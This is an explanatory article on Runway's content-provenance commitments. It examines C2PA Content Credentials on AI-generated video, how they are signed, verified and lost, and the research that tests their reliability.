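# Runway's content provenance commitments and the C2PA credentials on its generated video

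## What Runway has promised about marking its videos

Runway is an American company, founded in 2018, that makes AI models for generating and editing video. Its early users were video editors, filmmakers and designers who wanted to automate manual work, according to Contrary Research's start-up profiles. Gen-3 Alpha, one of its main series of numbered models, was announced in June 2024 and produced ten-second scenes from a text prompt, a still image or recorded footage, VentureBeat reported at the time. By autumn 2026 the series had reached Gen-4.5. Sacra, an investment research firm, also describes a "Media Router" that picks a model for each job by quality, cost and speed. Submissions to Runway's AI film festival rose from 300 in 2023 to 6,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

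Since June 2024, Runway has also promised that its videos carry a record of where they came from, in a format that much of the media and technology industry shares. At different times, it has made three claims about that record: that Runway marks every video it generates, that people can trace content to its source, and that users can tell AI video from real video.

### Records, watermarks and labels

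Provenance is the record of who or what made a media file, with which tool, and what changed afterwards. The obvious place to keep this record is the file's metadata, the data stored beside the picture and sound, like the date and location in a phone photo. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so it proves little. Content Credentials are provenance metadata with a cryptographic signature, which lets a checking tool establish who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since. Google Cloud calls the result "tamper-evident", meaning that changes to the record can be detected. The credentials can still be lost, however. OpenAI, which attaches them to its own output, warns users that a screenshot or a file conversion is enough to remove them.

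The standard behind Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that dates its founding to early 2021. Its founding papers at the Joint Development Foundation list Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as the first steering committee. C2PA drew on the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which Adobe had founded in 2019, and Project Origin, which worked on tracking the history of news content.

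To add an invisible watermark, the generator makes small changes to the picture or sound itself, too slight for a viewer to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. Because the signal is in the pixels, it may survive a screenshot that would discard the metadata. OpenAI explains in its guidance on images that a watermark generally gives less context than metadata, and it uses both where it can.

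Viewers can't see a credential or an invisible watermark, so a video carrying both can look the same to them as a video with neither. They learn something only if someone runs a checking tool, or if a platform reads the data and displays a label, which is a visible notice that AI made or altered the content. A visible watermark, such as a company logo in the corner of the frame, may tip off a viewer who knows what the company does, but software built to read credentials does not detect it.

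### Runway's statements from 2024 to 2026

Runway made its first promise about marking its videos on 17 June 2024, in *Introducing Gen-3 Alpha* (2024), the announcement of its new model. Anastasis Germanidis, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote that the model would come with "a new set of safeguards", including an improved in-house moderation system and "C2PA provenance standards". He did not specify what the credential would record or whether every file would get one. Provenance does not come up in the long interview with Germanidis that VentureBeat published the same day.

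Runway went much further on 7 October 2024 in *Foundations for Safe Generative Media*, a post by Deepti Ghadiyaram. Ghadiyaram wrote that the company had adopted the C2PA standards "to trace whether a given media item is generated or authentic". According to the post, Runway did this by putting invisible watermarks on "every Runway generation, thereby retaining evidence in the metadata" of the video's AI origin. Ghadiyaram wrote that the technology would detect misuse and let users tell AI-generated content from real content.

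Two of the three claims, that Runway marks everything and that users can tell the difference, come from this passage. The second is hard to achieve with a credential. A valid Runway credential is good evidence that a video came from Runway, but a missing one is evidence of very little, since the video might be camera footage, another generator's output, or a Runway clip that lost its metadata. Credentials on Runway's own files can therefore identify some AI video, but they cannot certify the rest as authentic.

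The sentence about watermarks has a more basic problem, which is that it runs two techniques together. Putting a watermark in the pixels does not keep evidence in the metadata, because the metadata is somewhere else. There are at least three ways to make sense of it:

- Ghadiyaram used "invisible watermark" loosely, for metadata that viewers don't see. On this reading Runway had only Content Credentials.
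- Runway used both techniques, and the sentence compressed them into one.
- The watermark held an identifier that led back to a stored copy of the metadata. C2PA's founding charter did ask its technical group to find ways of recovering provenance data for files that no longer contain it, and a watermark can do that job.

Only the third reading makes the "thereby" literally correct, but it requires a database of stored records and a service for looking them up, and Ghadiyaram mentions neither. The first seems the most likely because the sentence is meant to explain how Runway had adopted C2PA, but this is a guess.

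Runway has documented its use of C2PA, naming the standard in June 2024, again that October, and on its safety page in 2026. Its only statement about an invisible watermark is the one sentence by Ghadiyaram, which gives no name for the method, no detector that outsiders could run, and no figure for how well the signal survives compression. The same post gives many figures on other subjects. Ghadiyaram reported that Runway's moderation system caught 88% of the content it should have caught, compared with 79% for the best outside product the company had tested, and wrongly flagged 2.8% of acceptable material, compared with 5.6%. The post also gives percentages for skin tone and gender in generated people. It gives no measurements for provenance, not even the share of downloaded files that contained a credential.

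By August 2026, Runway had reduced the promise to one line. On its safety page, under the heading "Provenance signals", it wrote that it implements C2PA so that AI-generated content "can be traced back to its source". The third claim comes from this line. C2PA is the only signal on the page, despite the plural heading. The promise no longer includes watermarks or the assurance that users will be able to tell what is real, and the line about provenance doesn't include the word "every".

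That makes the 2026 wording easier to defend, though "source" is vague. Content Credentials typically record which tool made or processed a file and when, so the word most naturally means that a checker can trace a video to Runway. Nothing on the safety page suggests that Runway is making the much larger promise that a checker can trace a video to the customer who typed the prompt.

The word "every" has become harder to interpret. Runway's services for businesses now include models from other developers, and in the summer of 2026 a banner across its website offered unlimited use of Seedance 2.5, which comes from the Chinese company ByteDance. Adobe, in turn, offers Runway's Gen-4.5 in its Firefly tools. Neither Ghadiyaram's post nor the safety page specifies whether a Seedance clip made on Runway's site or a Gen-4.5 clip made in Firefly counts as a "Runway generation".

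### What taking part in C2PA amounts to

A company can be involved with Content Credentials in several ways, which carry very different commitments. The least demanding is to use the open standard, and the CAI provides free, open-source software for creating, checking and displaying credentials. Runway means that it uses the standard when it writes that it implements C2PA.

Joining the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) does not show whether a company marks its output. The CAI's *Membership* page describes membership as free and open to all, and its *Our members* page puts the total above 4,000. Members get meetings, early access to materials and a kit of logos. Runway does not mention the CAI in any of its three statements.

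Runway belongs to C2PA as a contributor, the only free level of the three membership levels. In an introduction for prospective members, C2PA (2025) priced a general membership at $5,000 and a steering membership at $27,000, on top of the fee for joining its parent organisation, the Linux Foundation. In late November 2026, C2PA's *Membership* page listed "Runway AI, Inc." among several hundred contributors, including the *New York Times*, Bank of America and the Photographic Society of America. Synthesia and HeyGen, which make AI video of talking presenters, are also contributors. OpenAI and Google, which have both competed with Runway in video generation, sit on the steering committee. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026.

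Under the project's charter, contributors such as Runway may join whichever working groups the steering committee opens to them. They have no seat on that committee and no say in decisions that go to a supermajority vote, so Runway has little formal power over the standard it uses. It also has few obligations under the charter, which covers matters such as copyright, patents and antitrust law. No member at any level "is obligated to announce or market any products" based on the project, so a company could belong to C2PA without attaching credentials to any of its files. Runway's membership shows some interest in the standard, but does not bind the company to its promise to mark videos.

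C2PA membership does not include certification, in which C2PA assesses a particular product against its requirements. Runway did not claim certification in its 2024 statements or on the 2026 safety page. The public evidence of its participation is therefore its own statement that it uses the standard and C2PA's listing of it as a non-paying member.

### What Runway asks of its users

Runway's rules do very little to keep the credential on a video once a customer has downloaded it. In its usage policy of 6 March 2026, Runway (2026) does not require customers to label a video as AI-generated or to leave its credentials in place. The policy does prohibit using the service to defraud, scam or "deliberately mislead others", to impersonate a person or organisation, or to misrepresent an affiliation with one. It also bans using another person's image, video or voice without permission. The rest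 of the policy covers child safety, violence, sexual content, harassment and intellectual property, with extra rules for Runway's interactive characters and games.

These rules prohibit deliberate deception. Someone who makes a realistic street scene, exports it from an editing program that drops the metadata, and posts it without comment has probably broken none of them. If viewers mistake the clip for news footage, the policy applies only if the person intended that.

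Runway's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), in the version of 11 May, bars users from removing "proprietary markings contained on or in the Services". But the agreement classes generated video as the customer's content, separate from the services, so a credential inside a downloaded clip is hard to describe as a marking on the services. A record of how a file was made is not obviously "proprietary" either. A court might read the clause more broadly, but the wording would be strange if it were meant to protect provenance data. The agreement's rules on user conduct prohibit deceptive content and impersonation, much as the usage policy does, but do not require labels.

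Runway has since revised the agreement. The version of 15 September 2026 expressly binds users to the usage policy, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy itself seems unchanged, since ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows it still dated March ten days later.

In its separate enterprise terms of 1 June 2026, Runway (2026) makes business customers responsible for all use of the output and for judging whether it is legal and appropriate, with human review where that makes sense. The usage restrictions do not themselves require labels, but they forbid breaking any applicable law, so a business that omits a legally required label could also be in breach of contract. Developers who build Runway's models into their own apps under the general terms must display a "Powered by Runway" notice with a link. This notice goes on the app's interface, so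 the person making the video will see it, but people who come across the video later will not.

Runway puts a visible watermark on all videos from free accounts, according to its *Free plan details*, and customers on the Standard plan or above can generate without it. This watermark is unrelated to the invisible one in Ghadiyaram's post, and it functions more as branding than as disclosure. It also covers a small part of the video people make with Runway, because a free account comes with 125 credits that never renew, and its holder cannot buy more without upgrading. Anyone who produces Runway video in quantity is therefore on a paid plan, where the visible watermark is optional.

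## How a credential is attached to a Runway video and checked

On Runway's paid plans, the Content Credential is the only mark the company has documented in more than one sentence. It is a manifest, a signed block of data that normally sits inside the video file.

### How the generator builds the manifest

Suppose a customer types a prompt and Runway's model generates a five-second MP4. The software that writes the credential starts by collecting assertions, which are individual statements about the file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide for developers, sets out the minimum for a new AI video. The assertions should include a "created" action with these details:

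- the time of creation
- the software agent, which is the name of the tool, usually with a version number
- the source type, a standard term for how the content came about, which for a video made entirely by AI is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"

The generator can also add a disclosure that names the model and indicates how closely a human guided it. It can store the prompt too, though C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information. A checker reading a manifest with only the minimum information would learn that a particular tool made the video with AI at a particular time, but not what the customer asked for.

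Next, the software calculates a hash of the file, a short, fixed-length number that changes completely if the data changes even slightly. It skips the part of the file reserved for the manifest, since a manifest can't contain a hash of itself. The software then adds the hash to the manifest as another assertion, called the hash binding, which ties the manifest's statements to this particular video.

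The software then lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a short document called the claim. It signs the claim with a private key that only the signer should have. It adds the signature to the manifest, along with the signing certificate, which contains the matching public key and the signer's name. Finally, the software writes the manifest into the MP4.

### What happens when one byte changes

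A file containing only the letter "a" illustrates how the hash binding works. Its hash under SHA-256, a common hash function, begins ca978112. If someone changes the letter to "b", the hash begins 3e23e816. A checking tool recalculates the hash from the file it has received, compares it with the one in the manifest, and reports a mismatch.

Changing one byte is enough to make the check fail, even in a video of many millions of bytes. In *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs*, Mei, Tian, Shu and colleagues (2026) changed a single byte of the video data in three signed files, and their checking software rejected all three. The check only detects that the file has changed since it was signed, and can't distinguish a malicious edit from a harmless one.

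A forger can't hide the change by replacing the video's hash in the manifest, because the claim contains a hash of the assertion that holds it. Altering the claim to match would invalidate the signature. Copying a genuine manifest into a different video also fails, because the manifest's hash was computed from the original. The remaining option is to sign a new claim with a different key. Mei and colleagues tried three transplanted manifests and three forged certificate chains, and the software detected all six.

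### What a passed check proves

A valid signature proves that whoever held the private key signed exactly these statements, but not who that was, since anyone can create a key and a certificate with any name on it. The tool therefore also checks that the certificate is of a type suitable for signing credentials, then follows the chain of authorities that vouch for it up to a root certificate. If that root is on the tool's trust list, the tool accepts the signer's identity.

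The certificate must also have been in force, and not revoked by its issuer, at the time of signing. An independent time-stamp shows when the signing took place. Without one, C2PA's technical specification requires the tool to use the date of the check instead, so a credential that passes this year can fail next year because the certificate has expired.

C2PA calls a manifest "Valid" if it has a sound signature, made with a certificate that was in force, and nobody has altered it. The manifest is "Trusted" if the certificate also leads to a root certificate that the checker accepts. If a Runway video passes every test, the checker has good evidence that Runway signed the statements in the manifest and that the video is unchanged. This reasonably supports the company's claim that people can trace content to its source.

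These checks do not establish that the statements are true. C2PA's explainer on Content Credentials says that credentials carry no judgement about the truth of the data in them. A company could sign a manifest that describes an AI video as camera footage, and the calculations would still come out correctly. The protections against this are the signer's reputation and any action C2PA or the certificate authority takes against a signer caught lying.

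A credential also cannot prove which model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, produced a video. The signature covers the company's description of its model, but the computation runs on the company's servers, where outsiders cannot observe it. If a company substituted a cheaper model and signed the usual model's name, the file would still pass the check.

Golaszewski, Krawetz, Sherman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that C2PA could mislead people who rely on it too early, and they advise against using it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Identifying a clip as Runway's usually requires less certainty than those uses, unless the clip appears in a news report or a court case.

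### Certification and the trust lists

C2PA's trust list contains certificate authorities, the organisations that issue signing certificates, and not AI companies. Generators that pass C2PA's certification programme appear on a separate public list of products. An authority on the trust list issues certificates to certified products, which use them to sign their files.

To get certified, a company signs a legal agreement with C2PA and submits evidence about its product. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the evidence includes how the product generates and stores its keys and how it guards against abuse. The rest of the system depends on secure keys, because a thief with a company's private key could sign anything in its name. C2PA assigns one of two assurance levels, and the level goes into the signing certificate, where a checking tool can read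 it.

Before this programme existed, C2PA used an interim trust list to decide which signers its public Verify website would recognise. C2PA describes the list as a temporary measure for early adopters, and froze it to new entries on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on the list continue to work until they expire, and content signed while they were in force remains valid under the older rules.

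During the changeover, tools can give different results for the same file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* allows a checker to consult both the interim list and the new one, as long as it distinguishes between them. In February 2026 the Verify website still used only the interim list, so it would have treated a signer that was only on the new list as unknown.

Even if Runway's certificate leads to a listed root, its product might not be certified, because signers could get onto the interim list without going through the certification programme.

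### The Gen-4.5 clip in the November 2026 census

Mei and colleagues, at TokenRhythm Technologies and two Chinese universities, studied whether someone who buys AI video through a reseller can prove which model produced it. A reseller might charge for an expensive model and deliver the output of a cheap one. The researchers bought 605 clips from 19 commercial video models through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, and examined the provenance data in each file.

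Clips from 18 of the 19 models carried some metadata. The exception was Seedance 1.5 Pro, an older ByteDance model, whose 61 clips had none. Eight models used C2PA, and ten used a Chinese national standard for labelling AI content. Outsiders could not check the integrity data under the Chinese standard because the companies had not supplied the keys.

Runway's Gen-4.5 was one of the eight models that used C2PA, and the researchers bought one clip. Its manifest named the software agent and gave the version as 4.5.0, but it failed validation with the code "signingCredential.invalid". The results for the C2PA models were:

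| Company and models | Clips | What the signed data identified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BytePlus: Seedance 2.5, 2.0 Fast and 2.0 Mini | 187 | The exact model | All passed, with a root outside C2PA's trust list |
| Black Forest Labs: FLUX.3 | 1 | The model | Passed, with the same root as BytePlus |
| Runway: Gen-4.5 | 1 | The software agent and its version | Failed, with a root on a C2PA list |
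| xAI: Grok Imagine 1.5 and 1.5 Lite | 142 | A product name shared by both models | Signer not authenticated |

The table leaves out a single clip from a fourth BytePlus model, Seedance 2.0, which also passed.

Runway's result, "invalid", means that the certificate itself is unsuitable for signing credentials. A signing certificate must, for example, state the purposes for which its owner may use it, and it must not authorise its owner to issue further certificates. A listed authority can issue good certificates that break these rules because it made them for another purpose. The result is odd because the most common worry about a certificate is that a tool cannot link it to an accepted root, and the specification has a different code for that, "signingCredential.untrusted".

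Mei and colleagues don't give a cause for Runway's failure. Runway may still have been using a certificate from the interim period, which newer checking software did not accept, but the published results don't confirm this. They also don't specify which of C2PA's lists contained the root.

BytePlus's clips passed where Runway's fell short, but a tool that relied only on C2PA's trust list would have marked BytePlus's signer as untrusted. The certificates of BytePlus, a ByteDance company, lead to a root that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, trusts for signing email. The clips passed because the researchers had decided in advance which root and company name they would accept. They made a similar allowance for FLUX.3 and Runway by accepting roots from either C2PA's or Mozilla's lists, but this could not help Runway because its root was not the problem.

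Clips from xAI's Grok had the weakest evidence of who signed them. Each came with a new self-signed certificate marked "LOCAL USE ONLY". A signature made with such a certificate can show that the file hasn't changed since signing, but anyone could create a similar one in xAI's name.

Because the Runway clip's manifest isn't valid, C2PA's specification says a checking tool should not display its data. If the tool displays the data anyway, it must warn the viewer not to attribute it to the signer. Anyone who opened the manifest could still read the version number, but a forger could have typed the same number. In this case, the credential did not do what Runway's safety page promises.

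A single clip can't show how often this fault occurs. If only 5% of Runway's files had it, a researcher who bought one clip would still have a 5% chance of getting a faulty one. For BytePlus, no failures in 187 clips puts the plausible failure rate below about 1.6%, assuming the clips are a fair sample of everything BytePlus produces. However, companies often sign many files with the same certificate, as BytePlus did. If Runway did too, every file signed with that certificate probably had the same fault.

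The clip also came through OpenRouter, so the test did not cover a file downloaded from Runway's own website, which Runway might sign differently. OpenRouter seems unlikely to have caused the error, because processing the video would usually break the hash or remove the manifest, and swapping the certificate would invalidate the signature. It could only have caused this particular error by signing the file again.

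The result may also be out of date. Eight days after the main purchases, the researchers bought another clip from six of the models and found that Kling 3.0 Pro had started attaching a C2PA manifest. They did not retest Runway. The census is decent evidence that at least one Runway file carried a defective credential in November 2026, and that is a good reason to test a few hundred more.

### Real footage edited with Aleph

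Aleph is Runway's model for altering existing video, for instance by replacing the background behind a speaker. An edited video is harder to describe than one made from a prompt, because it is only partly AI-generated. The C2PA standard handles this by recording the file's history in stages.

Suppose a news camera signs its footage and an editor then changes the background with AI. According to C2PA's guide, the new manifest should begin with an "opened" action instead of "created" and refer to the camera's file as its parent. The new manifest links to the camera's manifest with a hash. The editing tool then adds an action for the change, with a source type showing that AI altered existing material. It also calculates a new hash of the video, since the camera's hash no longer matches the edited version.

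The tool can also record which part of the video it changed, by time, by area of the picture, or both. C2PA's example is a face replacement between 32.5 and 47 seconds, within a rectangle that covers 30% of the frame's width and 45% of its height. A viewer's software could draw a box around the face during those seconds.

What a credential records about an edit to camera footage depends heavily on the editing tool. C2PA lets developers omit the edited region when their software doesn't work within clear boundaries, which may well apply to a generative model that redraws whole frames. If the region is included, a checker can confirm only that nobody has altered the description since signing, not that the edit stayed inside the region. If the tool ignores the camera's manifest and writes a plain "created" action, the record of the real footage is lost.

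The BBC tried a version of this with Sony in 2025, using the PXW-Z300, which Sony describes as the first camcorder to embed digital signatures in video files. The BBC's research department used Aleph to combine real footage with AI-generated backgrounds, according to a press release that September (Sony, 2025). The video featured Marc Cieslak, the BBC's AI correspondent, and was part of a development programme run by the broadcasting trade show IBC. It was meant to show how convincing such a mixture can be, and how viewers could use credentials to check whether a camera had captured a video, who had published it and whether anyone had manipulated it.

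Sony's release does not specify whether Aleph's output carried a Runway credential. The demonstration would not have needed one, because if the camera signs the original and the BBC signs what it publishes, a viewer can check either file regardless of what Runway does. The trial is therefore better evidence for signing real footage at the camera than for Runway's handling of edits. *Power to the people*, a trade-press article about the project in TVBEurope, quotes Parnall, a participant, as saying "We're all taking small steps at this point".

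### When Runway serves another company's model

Runway also doesn't say in its October 2024 post or on its safety page who signs the videos it makes with other companies' models, such as Seedance 2.5. The C2PA standard allows several arrangements, and which one is used determines the company a checker would trace the video to.

Runway could pass on the file unchanged. OpenRouter sold the Seedance 2.5 clips in the census, and they still arrived with BytePlus's signature, so a reseller can do this. If Runway did, a checker would trace a video made on Runway's website to BytePlus, and Runway's name might not appear.

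Alternatively, Runway could sign the video itself and record the Seedance file as an ingredient, C2PA's term for material that went into the finished file. The video's history would then include both companies. Runway could do this even if the supplier provides no manifest, because C2PA lets the signer state that an ingredient came from generative AI. Runway would then be vouching for a fact that only it and its supplier know.

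The worst outcome for a viewer is that Runway converts the supplier's file, loses the original manifest and doesn't add its own. A buyer can't infer which of these outcomes will occur from the model's name. Kling 3.0 Pro's files went from having only Chinese metadata to also having a self-signed C2PA manifest within eight days, so the credential on a third-party video may depend on when the video was made as well as which website sold it.

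## How credentials are lost before a viewer sees them

The credential on a Runway video is useful to viewers only if something reads it before it is lost, whichever company signed it. This loss is usually called stripping, whether or not anyone intended it. Most stripping is probably accidental, because ordinary video software discards manifests during normal use.

### Why conversion removes the manifest

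An MP4 file holds the compressed picture and sound, plus smaller blocks of other data, one of which is the manifest. A video player needs only the picture and sound, so the file plays the same without the manifest.

To re-encode a video, a program decompresses the frames, compresses them again with new settings, and writes a new file. It copies the old file's other blocks, including the C2PA manifest, only if its developers programmed it to, and many programs don't support C2PA. Even if the program copied the manifest, a checking tool would report a mismatch, because the hash in the manifest was computed from the old file's bytes. The proper solution is to sign a new manifest that refers to the old one, as an editing tool should, but then the program's owner needs a signing certificate and has to vouch for the conversion.

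Remuxing a video copies its compressed picture and sound into a new container without changing them, but it can leave out the C2PA manifest. A screen recording also lacks the manifest, because the recorder captures what appears on the display and doesn't read the original file.

Uploading a video often removes its credentials, just as re-encoding it at home does. Large platforms typically make several compressed copies of each video, for different screens and connection speeds, and show viewers those copies instead of the original. Viewers of a correctly signed Runway clip may therefore see an unsigned version. The platform can compensate by reading the credential when the video is uploaded and adding its own label.

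In *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs*, Mei and colleagues used FFmpeg, a free video-processing program, to repackage and re-encode a few of the clips they had bought. Three Seedance clips and one FLUX.3 clip had passed verification before conversion, but none passed afterwards. Every conversion also removed the manifest from three Grok clips and from their one Runway clip, whose credential had already failed validation.

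The samples are tiny and include only one Runway file. That matters less than usual because FFmpeg generally treats similar files the same way. The bigger limitation is that the test covers only FFmpeg, and an editing suite that supports C2PA could behave differently.

The manifests disappeared even when the researchers set FFmpeg to copy the metadata. With the same setting, labels in the Chinese national format survived in all three clips from each company tested. These labels are ordinary text tags, which FFmpeg can copy.

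### What four platforms did with marked files

In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested how well platforms recognise marked files (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They used ten AI tools to generate a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. The tools were Meta AI, CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe Firefly, HappyHorse, Kling, Luma, and one each from OpenAI and Runway. Some tools could produce only one of the two formats, so there were 17 files.

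Before uploading the files, the researchers checked what marks they carried. Fifteen had machine-readable signals, and 11 of those had Content Credentials that the Content Authenticity Initiative's public Verify website could read. Luma's two files had only a visible watermark. The researchers then posted the files from empty accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and looked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

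The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The middle column below narrows the results to the five videos with readable Content Credentials, which is the closest comparison for a signed Runway video:

| Platform | All uploads labelled | Videos with Content Credentials labelled | Runway's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 5 of 5 | Labelled |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 4 of 5 | Not labelled |
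| X | 7 of 17 | 3 of 5 | Labelled |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 3 of 5 | Images not accepted |

The study lists Runway video as "not available", so it doesn't show how platforms treat Runway's main product. The Runway file was a still image from Gen-4. TikTok names C2PA metadata among its detection methods but missed this image and both of OpenAI's files. YouTube, which also names C2PA, missed the Grok and OpenAI videos.

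A label doesn't prove that a platform read a credential. YouTube labelled the Luma video, although the researchers found no machine-readable signal in it. YouTube also uses an internal detection system, which may explain the label.

The results are still better than those of an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. Using files from Meta, Google and OpenAI, Indicator found that Instagram labelled 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube roughly half. The two tests used different files, so the improvement is hard to measure precisely.

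The researchers then downloaded their posts where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could detect. TikTok consistently attached a new C2PA signal recording its own label, and YouTube did so for some posts. The other platforms generally didn't, so someone who saves a labelled video from one of them and posts it elsewhere may pass on a file with no readable credential.

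Labelling was less common among posts that the researchers had not made. They collected 10,722 posts through keyword searches and examined 500 by hand. In that sample, searches for risky subjects such as war, elections and disasters had turned up 43 realistic fakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform label. The researchers could not determine why the other 29 had none. Their creators may have used tools that add no marks, or the marks may have been lost before upload.

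### How the losses multiply

For a viewer to see a label that comes from a credential, four things have to go right. The generator must sign the clip, the credential must survive until the platform receives it, the platform must read it, and the platform must display the result where people will notice. If each share counts only the clips that passed the previous stage, the overall share is their product:

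share labelled = signed × surviving × read × displayed

As an illustration, take 1,000 AI clips and suppose that the shares are 95%, 50%, 75% and 60%:

- 950 clips leave the generator with a credential.
- 475 still have it when they reach the platform.
- About 356 have a credential that the platform reads and acts on.
- About 214 get a label that viewers can see without clicking.

The first two percentages are invented. The third matches the 15 labels out of 20 uploads in the middle column above. The fourth is the share of Instagram's AI labels that were directly visible in the larger collection of posts. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

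In this example, signing every clip would raise the total only from 214 to 225, while raising credential survival from 50% to 90% would raise it to about 385. Most of what determines whether a viewer sees a label is therefore outside Runway's control, even if it signs everything. The calculation leaves out labels that creators add themselves or that platforms add by other means.

It is still worth checking whether a video was signed correctly in the first place. When OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2, it said that all Sora videos embed C2PA metadata. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a user who tested downloads, disputes this. A faulty certificate, like the one on the Gen-4.5 clip, could also cause a credential to be lost when a platform reads it, if the platform accepts only valid credentials.

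### When a surviving credential misleads

A credential describes the file, not the caption above it. Someone could post a Runway clip of a flooded street with a valid credential and a caption naming a real town. Anyone who opened the credential would learn that AI made the clip, but most people scrolling past would only read the caption.

The opposite mistake, dismissing real footage as fake, may be harder to prevent. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes an attack in which someone makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph. The editing tool accurately records that it used AI, but if a platform reduces this record to a label reading "AI", people can dismiss a real event as fake. The same could happen to genuine footage of a protest after someone tidied the sky in Runway's Aleph. The report proposes showing viewers which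 part changed, with a thumbnail of the original where possible. For this to work, the editing tool must record the edited region and the platform must have room to display it.

Anyone can also imitate the small "Cr" icon that marks Content Credentials by placing a picture of it on a video. Only a real icon opens the signed record. Young and colleagues suggest teaching people the difference, but this seems a weak defence because the icon is meant to reassure viewers at a glance.

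Other problems lie in the standard itself. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski and colleagues argue that versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specifications fail to achieve even the coalition's own two security goals. These are that checking tools can detect tampering with the credential, and that they can detect changes to the protected parts of the file. The main objections are:

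- **Revoked certificates.** The specifications don't require tools to check whether an issuer has withdrawn a certificate. Nikon revoked one in November 2025 after a user showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI image. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another tool called it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.
- **Time-stamps.** The signed data contains no reference to the independent time-stamp, so the researchers could replace it without the tools noticing.
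- **Unprotected regions.** Signers may leave some parts of a file out of the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone did this with location data, and the researchers changed a photo's location without breaking the credential.
- **Certification.** C2PA's programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine source code.

C2PA made revocation checks optional because of privacy concerns, and it permits unprotected regions so that people can remove sensitive details later. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that tools could download lists of revoked certificates, which would reveal less than the online lookups C2PA allows, and that extra signatures would handle removals better. They report that version 2.3, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. In its July guide for developers,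 C2PA argues more broadly that without shared mechanisms, people and platforms cannot reliably tell camera footage from AI output. That is a good argument for a standard, but it doesn't settle whether revocation checks should be compulsory.

Software tested by Mei and colleagues correctly classified all 18 altered or misused files they gave it, which seems to conflict with the claim that C2PA fails all its goals. But the software applied stricter rules than C2PA requires, and they ran a separate revocation check for BytePlus. The claim and the test results can both be true if the cryptography is sound but C2PA's rules for tools that check credentials are too loose. The location problem hardly matters for Runway's viewers, since generated video has no filming location. Revocation would matter a great deal if someone stole Runway's key.

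### Recovering a lost manifest

The proposed fix for stripping is for the generator to store a copy of the manifest in a database and embed an identifying number in the picture as an invisible watermark. If a file later arrives without its manifest, a checking tool reads the number and retrieves the copy. It then calculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the recovered manifest.

A fingerprint can do the same job without altering the picture. Unlike the hash binding, it is a number calculated from what the picture looks like, so small changes to the picture leave the number the same or nearly the same. The tool searches a database for a match.

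Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, examined 60 combinations of results from the manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Twenty gave high confidence that the file was unchanged and its provenance statements were as signed. In 16 of these, the file still had its own matching manifest, so there was no need to recover one. The other four relied on a watermark to recover the manifest, and the file's hash had to match that manifest.

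This is a severe limit for online video because re-encoding changes the file's bytes, so the hash cannot match. The recovered manifest can still indicate which generator the picture came from, but it can't establish what anyone changed afterwards. That may be enough for a viewer who only wants to know whether AI was involved, but it would not be enough for a newsroom that needs to know whether it has the original clip.

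Microsoft's report advises toolmakers to consider showing the public only high-confidence results, and to keep weaker ones for forensic investigators. Tools that followed this advice strictly would show viewers no recovered provenance for most re-encoded video. The report does allow tools to display weaker results if they clearly distinguish them from high-confidence ones.

OpenAI has been more willing to show a watermark result on its own. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company's images would carry SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, alongside C2PA metadata. It also introduced a public tool that checks for both. OpenAI added SynthID to supported audio in July. The company says the watermark may remain when the metadata is gone, but does not describe using it to retrieve the lost manifest. A user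 whose image has lost its metadata can therefore learn that it came from OpenAI, but not necessarily the rest of its recorded history. If the tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive.

It was unclear whether OpenAI's arrangement covered video. In August 2026, OpenAI's help page listed signals for images and audio only, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in an OpenAI image but not in a Sora 2 video, which did have Content Credentials. SynthID does work on video. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced a version for its Veo model that marks every frame, but warned that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet". The September upload test gives some support for adding a watermark, because the signals that survived upload to the platforms were those that OpenAI's and Google's tools could read.

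Watermark detection is probabilistic, so a detector will sometimes miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. Compression, cropping and noise weaken the signal. Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to remove even the best current watermarks, and warn that a public detector can help attackers work out how. Keeping the detector private reduces that risk but prevents ordinary viewers from using it.

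Fingerprints have different weaknesses. Mei and colleagues built a matching system that combined a fingerprint with a direct comparison of the pictures, and tested it on altered copies of 30 clips. It recognised all 30 after re-encoding, but only three after a 5% crop and none after a half-second trim. It produced no false matches in more than 133,000 comparable pairs of clips made from different prompts. A more advanced system might recognise more cropped clips, but the company would still have to store fingerprints for every video it generated. Microsoft's report recommends that people review possible matches, and concludes that fingerprints can't provide high confidence on their own.

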